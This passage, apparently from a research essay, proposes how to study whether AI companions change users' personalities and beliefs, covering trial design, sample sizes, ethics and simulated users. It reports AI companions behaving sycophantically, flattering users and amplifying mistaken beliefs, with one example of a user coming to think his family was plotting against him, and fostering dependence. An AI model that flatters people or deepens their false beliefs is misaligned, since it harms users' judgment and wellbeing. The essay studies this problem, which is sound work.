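**Beliefs.** A single persuasive conversation moves someone who disagrees about 20% of the way toward the view being argued for. If 36% of that effect lasts a month, the user is still 7% of the way there, and if only 14% lasts in the longer run, 3%. The upper limit assumes that the companion makes a new argument every month, that each one closes 20% of the remaining gap, and that 60% of the accumulated change fades before the next. The change soon levels off at 29% just after each conversation and 12% just before the next. If nothing faded, the user would move 93% of the way in a year, so the rate of fading matters far more than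 the strength of any one argument.

The upper limit could be too low for a belief based on one mistaken fact, since correcting the fact may permanently remove the reason for the belief. It is probably too high for most companions, which either already agree with the user or would give in long before the fifth argument.

The pull model can't give a range for amplification, because the companion has no position of its own and the user moves further in the direction they were already going. In the three-week trial of an affirming chatbot, users' certainty didn't build up on average. But the average could be near zero even if a few users became far more certain. In a group of a thousand people, one man who came to believe that his family was plotting against him would hardly affect the mean.

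## What a decisive study would measure

No study of AI companions can yet replace these estimates with direct measurements. *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi and Hunter, 2026) reviewed 17 studies that followed people over time. Few tracked how users changed during the study. Most only compared a survey at the start with one at the end, which can't show whether a change builds up steadily or appears in the first week and then levels off.

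Studies of chatbot users are also often short and small. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. A year later, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reached 114 people who appear to be from the same group. The original experimental groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social connectedness or dependence on AI, even though some of the differences were as large as *d* = 0.43. A study of this size would therefore have little chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

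### Two personalities and two opinions

A better study would recruit adults who don't have an AI companion, randomly assign them to five groups and follow them for 18 months. Four groups would have a companion for the first 12 months. Each group's companion would be either outgoing or reserved, and either for or against a proposal that few people have strong views on, such as a new road toll. The fifth group would have no companion.

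Every companion user would be included in two comparisons, outgoing versus reserved companions and companions for versus against the toll. Eder and colleagues used the same design for conversations lasting a few minutes. Comparing companion users with the group without a companion would reveal displacement and any other effects that don't depend on the companion's personality.

Extraversion is a good trait to study first because a quiet companion can be as likeable as a lively one. A study of conscientiousness might lose most of the users assigned to a careless companion, since few people would want one.

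Comparing two companions with opposite personalities also makes an effect easier to detect. Suppose one scores 1.5 standard deviations above the average user on extraversion and the other scores 1.5 below. If users close 4% of the gap between themselves and their companion in a year, which matches the more likely of the earlier estimates, the two groups would differ by 0.12 standard deviations. Each group would differ from people without a companion by only about 0.06, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

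The simplest way to create the companions is to give one model different written instructions. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) did this with extraverted, conscientious and neutral assistants, and checked before the live study that the intended traits were visible in the replies. But users can override such instructions. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users asking a chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while a model with a strong steering vector shifted by less than 0.25.

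But steering can change more than the intended trait. Kirk and colleagues' model scored 37% on tests of sycophancy at its least relationship-seeking setting and 89% at its most. If an outgoing companion also agreed with users more, the study could not distinguish convergence from amplification. One remedy is to edit the replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their neutral chatbot. They asked the model, in a second request, to remove affirming language from each draft.

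### Why random assignment solves the problem of unusual scores

Suppose some participants score 1.5 standard deviations below the average on extraversion in the first survey, but their usual level is −1.2. Regression to the mean will bring them back to about −1.2 next time. If companions also pull users 4% of the way toward themselves in a year, the average scores will be:

| | First survey | One year later |
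|---|---|---|
| No companion | −1.50 | −1.20 |
| Outgoing companion (scores +1.5) | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Reserved companion (scores −1.5) | −1.50 | −1.21 |

A study that gave everyone the outgoing companion would find that these users had closed 14% of the gap (0.41 out of 3.0), more than three times the true figure. With random assignment, as in the Zurich study groups, regression to the mean affects both groups equally, here by 0.30. Researchers can then calculate pull from the difference between the groups:

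pull = (average later score with outgoing companion − average later score with reserved companion) / (outgoing companion's score − reserved companion's score)

Here that is 0.12/3.0, or 4%, the correct value. The comparison also removes the effects of growing older and of answering the same questions twice. If the two companions are equally pleasant to talk to, it also removes the effect of a better mood.

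### What to measure, and when

The researchers would survey everyone twice before access to the companions begins, then after 3, 6 and 12 months. Access would end at 12 months, and a last survey at 18 months would show which changes remained.

| Measure | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Long Big Five questionnaire | Slow change in traits and a brief shift |
| Ratings by two friends or relatives | Personality and self-concept |
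| Choices that cost time or effort | Behaviour and self-description |
| Mood, several times a day for a week | Usual mood and a lift after chatting |
| Beliefs, with confidence in each | Convergence and amplification |
| Hours spent with other people | Displacement and the other routes |
| Dated chat logs | Heavy and light use |
| The companion's traits and opinions | Change in the user and change in the companion |

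Participants should answer the trait questionnaire at least a day after their last chat, because shifts in how people describe themselves may fade within hours. The friends who rate them shouldn't know what the companion is like, so they don't look for the change they expect.

To measure behaviour, researchers could offer participants a real choice, as Kirk and colleagues did when they let people decide whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial. About 44% did, and they had reported more sadness about the conversations ending than the rest had (66 out of 100, compared with 36). A similar test of extraversion might let participants choose between a final interview on their own and a group call with strangers.

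Mood ratings need to cover the whole day. Kirk and colleagues asked about mood immediately before and after conversations, which measures the effect of a conversation but not how long it lasts. Zhao and colleagues sent participants a daily survey about their mood, how long they had spent socialising and how many people they had interacted with. Asking these questions five times a day, for one week at each stage, would show whether an improvement in mood lasts until the evening and whether the user is seeing less of other people.

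Participants would rate their agreement with the road toll from 0 to 100, and separately rate how confident they are. Someone could stay at 60 but go from unsure to certain, a change that the agreement rating alone would not show. Participants would also list a few beliefs about their own lives at the start, such as that their boss undervalues them. If companion users' confidence in these beliefs rises more than that of people without a companion, the companion is probably amplifying the beliefs.

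Chat logs would show how much people used the companion and what it told them. The dates of the messages also matter. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation might be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks could be a sign of a serious problem.

A decisive study would give users questionnaires rather than rely on software to estimate their traits from the chat logs. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are at best weak approximations tied to a particular context, and that someone who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. A user might also become livelier when writing to a lively companion but stay just as quiet at work.

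To catch any drift, independent raters should use transcripts to score the companion at every stage, without knowing which version they are reading.

### How many people it would take

The number of people who must finish the study in each of the two groups being compared is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − *r*²)/*d*²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. *r* is the correlation between people's first and last scores. A higher *r* reduces the number of people needed, because first scores then predict last scores better.

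For *d* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.8, the calculation is 2 × 7.84 × 0.36/0.01, or about 565 people per group. The table gives the figures for other cases:

| Effect to detect (*d*) | People per group if *r* = 0.8 | People per group if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 142 | 251 |
| 0.10 | 565 | 1,004 |
| 0.05 | 2,258 | 4,015 |

Scores a year apart will correlate at 0.8 only if the questionnaire is long and reliable. With a short one, 0.6 might be more realistic, and the study would need nearly twice as many people. Testing everyone twice at the start and averaging the results would cut the number needed from 565 to about 453, if any two tests correlate at 0.8.

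If 30% of participants drop out, researchers would have to recruit about 807 people per group to end up with 565. The full design would need 2,421 people, split equally between an outgoing companion, a reserved one and none. That is only about 400 more than the 2,028 people in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, but keeping them for 18 months would be much harder. Kirk and colleagues lost about 9% of those who started using the chatbot. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* lost 24% over a year, and Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of the Character.AI users they surveyed.

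Such a study would also be expensive. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid participants, paying 1,614 companion users to chat for an hour a week would cost about £1 million over a year, not counting surveys. Paying only for the surveys and letting people chat as much as they liked would be cheaper and more natural, but some would then hardly use the companion.

### People who stop using the companion

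Researchers should keep surveying people who abandon their companion and count them in the group they were assigned to. Suppose many outgoing people find the reserved companion dull and delete it. If the final survey included only those still using it, they would be more reserved on average than the original group. The companion would then seem to have made people more reserved, even if nobody's personality had changed.

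Counting everyone, including those who stop using the companion, avoids this error but makes the effect look smaller. If half the users stop in the first week and are unaffected, a true effect of 0.10 among the rest becomes 0.05 for the whole group. Detecting the smaller effect would take 2,258 people per group instead of 565. A short trial period before random assignment could screen out people who dislike chatting with companions, but the results would then apply only to people who enjoy it.

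Some people in the group without a companion will find one anyway. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' trial began, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Forbidding such use for 18 months would be unrealistic, so researchers should ask participants in every survey whether they use other chatbots.

### Who can ethically take part

It is hard to justify giving a companion to someone with suicidal thoughts or a recent episode of psychosis just to see what happens. Excluding such people makes the study safer, but then a reassuring average result wouldn't apply to the users researchers worry about most. For vulnerable people who already have a companion, researchers could randomly assign a change they expect to help, such as making the companion less quick to agree. That would test the effect of constant agreement without exposing anyone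 to a new risk.

Even healthy participants need protection. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could press a button during any conversation to end it and alert the researchers, and they used it only to report technical problems. Participants also received educational material every week and information about human-AI relationships at the end. A year-long study would need someone to check the logs for signs of a crisis, and participants should know this before they start confiding in the companion.

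Taking the companion away could cause distress too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companions, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. The risk extends to cold companions. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt worse afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Researchers should therefore tell participants the end date at the start, reduce their time with the companion gradually, and offer to restore access after the last survey.

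Mitchell and colleagues also recommend *dynamic consent*, which lets participants change what they have agreed to during a study. Someone who was happy to share chats about films may no longer want to share their chats after telling the companion about an affair.

### Who controls the companion

Companies hold most of the long-term conversations people have with chatbots, and an update could change every companion halfway through the study. Researchers can avoid both problems by running an open model on their own computers and leaving it unchanged for the year. Steering would require an open model anyway.

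However, an open model may be less capable than the companions available elsewhere, and it will seem old after a year. Participants might become bored with it or switch to something better. If the study then found no effect, a more engaging companion could still have one.

A partnership with a company would give researchers a better product and far more users, but the researchers would need the company to promise in writing not to change the companion or block publication. Without a partnership, researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories. Donated chats are more natural than those in a trial, where people know that researchers are reading, but they have no comparison group.

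### What cheaper designs can replace

In an *encouragement design*, researchers randomly offer some people an incentive to use a companion, such as a free subscription, and leave the choice to them. They estimate the effect on people who start because of the offer by dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in the share who use a companion. Nobody has to use a companion, but the study needs many more people. If the offer raises regular use from 10% to 35%, an effect of 0.10 on the extra users becomes a difference of only 0.025 between the groups, and detecting it takes about 9,000 people per group.

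The calculation is valid only if the offer has no effect on people except through their use of a companion. It estimates the effect of having a companion at all, so it can't separate convergence from displacement unless researchers randomly vary which companion they offer.

Abstention trials, like the one in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, study people who already use chatbots. They are well suited to detecting displacement but not lasting changes in traits. If two years with a companion had permanently made someone more outgoing, they would still be outgoing after two weeks without it, so the trial would find no difference, just as if the companion had never affected them. Forced updates can show how existing users respond to a change in the companion's personality, but researchers can't choose when an update happens or what it changes.

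### Simulated users

Researchers could also replace the human participants with language models that simulate users. This is quick and can't hurt anyone, and simulations are becoming longer and more detailed. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin et al., 2026) simulated 60 days of everyday life in which people's goals and activities changed over time. *SimAI* (Li, Narang et al., 2026) built simulated users from 516 psychotherapy cases and used them to find safety failures in long conversations between chatbots and vulnerable people.

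Simulated users have a particular weakness in studies of whether companions change people, because what the companion says can change which person the model is playing. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start playing a serious athlete, because that is the kind of man who usually has such conversations. If the coach speaks more generally, the model may play someone less active, even though it started from the same description.

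When a language model plays the user in a simulated companion study, it might start playing an outgoing user because the companion is outgoing. The results would look like convergence, even though the model had filled in a different user rather than simulated one who changed. This is the same problem as selection in surveys of real users. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because the model fills in the user's unspecified traits after it has seen the companion.

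Lin and colleagues propose asking simulated users about something the experiment can't have altered, such as their race. A study of AI companions could ask how many close friends they had at school. If the answers differ between users of outgoing and reserved companions, the two groups contain different kinds of people. Lin and colleagues found such differences in several major model families. Describing each user in more detail reduced the problem when the details were relevant to the experiment, but other details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

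A simulation's results can also come from the assumptions built into it. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated ten classrooms of students who consulted an AI. In all ten, students with an affirming AI ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on it than those in the control condition. But a language model was used to determine how each conversation changed a student's self-reliance, so the result may only reflect that model's assumptions. Tamai and Dan state that their figures don't measure effects on real people.

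Simulated users have matched real participants in some ways but not others. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), researchers simulated people who asked an AI for help with the board game Othello. As with real players, the assistant usually gave the correct answer when asked for a solution. But the simulation didn't reproduce a pattern in how the assistant responded to players who thought aloud. If simulated users differ from real ones over five turns of a board game, they are unlikely to be a reliable guide to how people respond to an AI companion over a year.

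Simulated conversations are still useful for preparing a trial. Researchers could run thousands of them to check whether the reserved companion stays reserved and whether either version responds badly to a user in crisis. They could then ask real people to judge the results. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) did this with a collection of 2,240 simulated conversations, and participants liked and trusted chatbots less when they showed companion-like behaviour such as validation. A similar finding before a trial would suggest that people might abandon one of the companions.

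### Which results would settle the question

The pattern across measures would matter more than any single score:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Users of outgoing companions become more extraverted than users of reserved ones, friends notice, and the difference remains six months after access ends | Lasting convergence |
| Only users' own ratings differ, and the difference disappears after access ends | A temporary shift in self-concept |
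| Users of both companions see less of other people and become lonelier than the group without one | Displacement |
| Companion users become more certain of what they already believed about their own lives | Amplification |

If friends confirm a difference at 12 months but it has disappeared by 18 months, the result would be harder to interpret. It would mean that the companion can keep someone more outgoing while they use it, but doesn't change them permanently. That distinction might hardly matter for a user who keeps the same companion for ten years.

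For beliefs, the two groups' companions would hold views on the road toll up to 100 points apart, so if users moved even 3% of the way toward their companion's view, the groups would differ by up to 3 points. A difference that remained at 18 months would be good evidence of lasting persuasion. If it had disappeared, the companion would have needed to keep arguing to maintain its influence.

A finding of no difference in traits would count against lasting change only if the companions had stayed different from each other and people had used them. With 565 people finishing in each group, the 95% interval around a result of zero would run from −0.07 to 0.07 standard deviations. Because the companions are 3 standard deviations apart, that would rule out a pull of more than about 2% a year, including the 4% that now seems more likely and the upper estimate of 11%. A pull of 1% could still exist,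 but detecting it would take more than 6,000 people per group.
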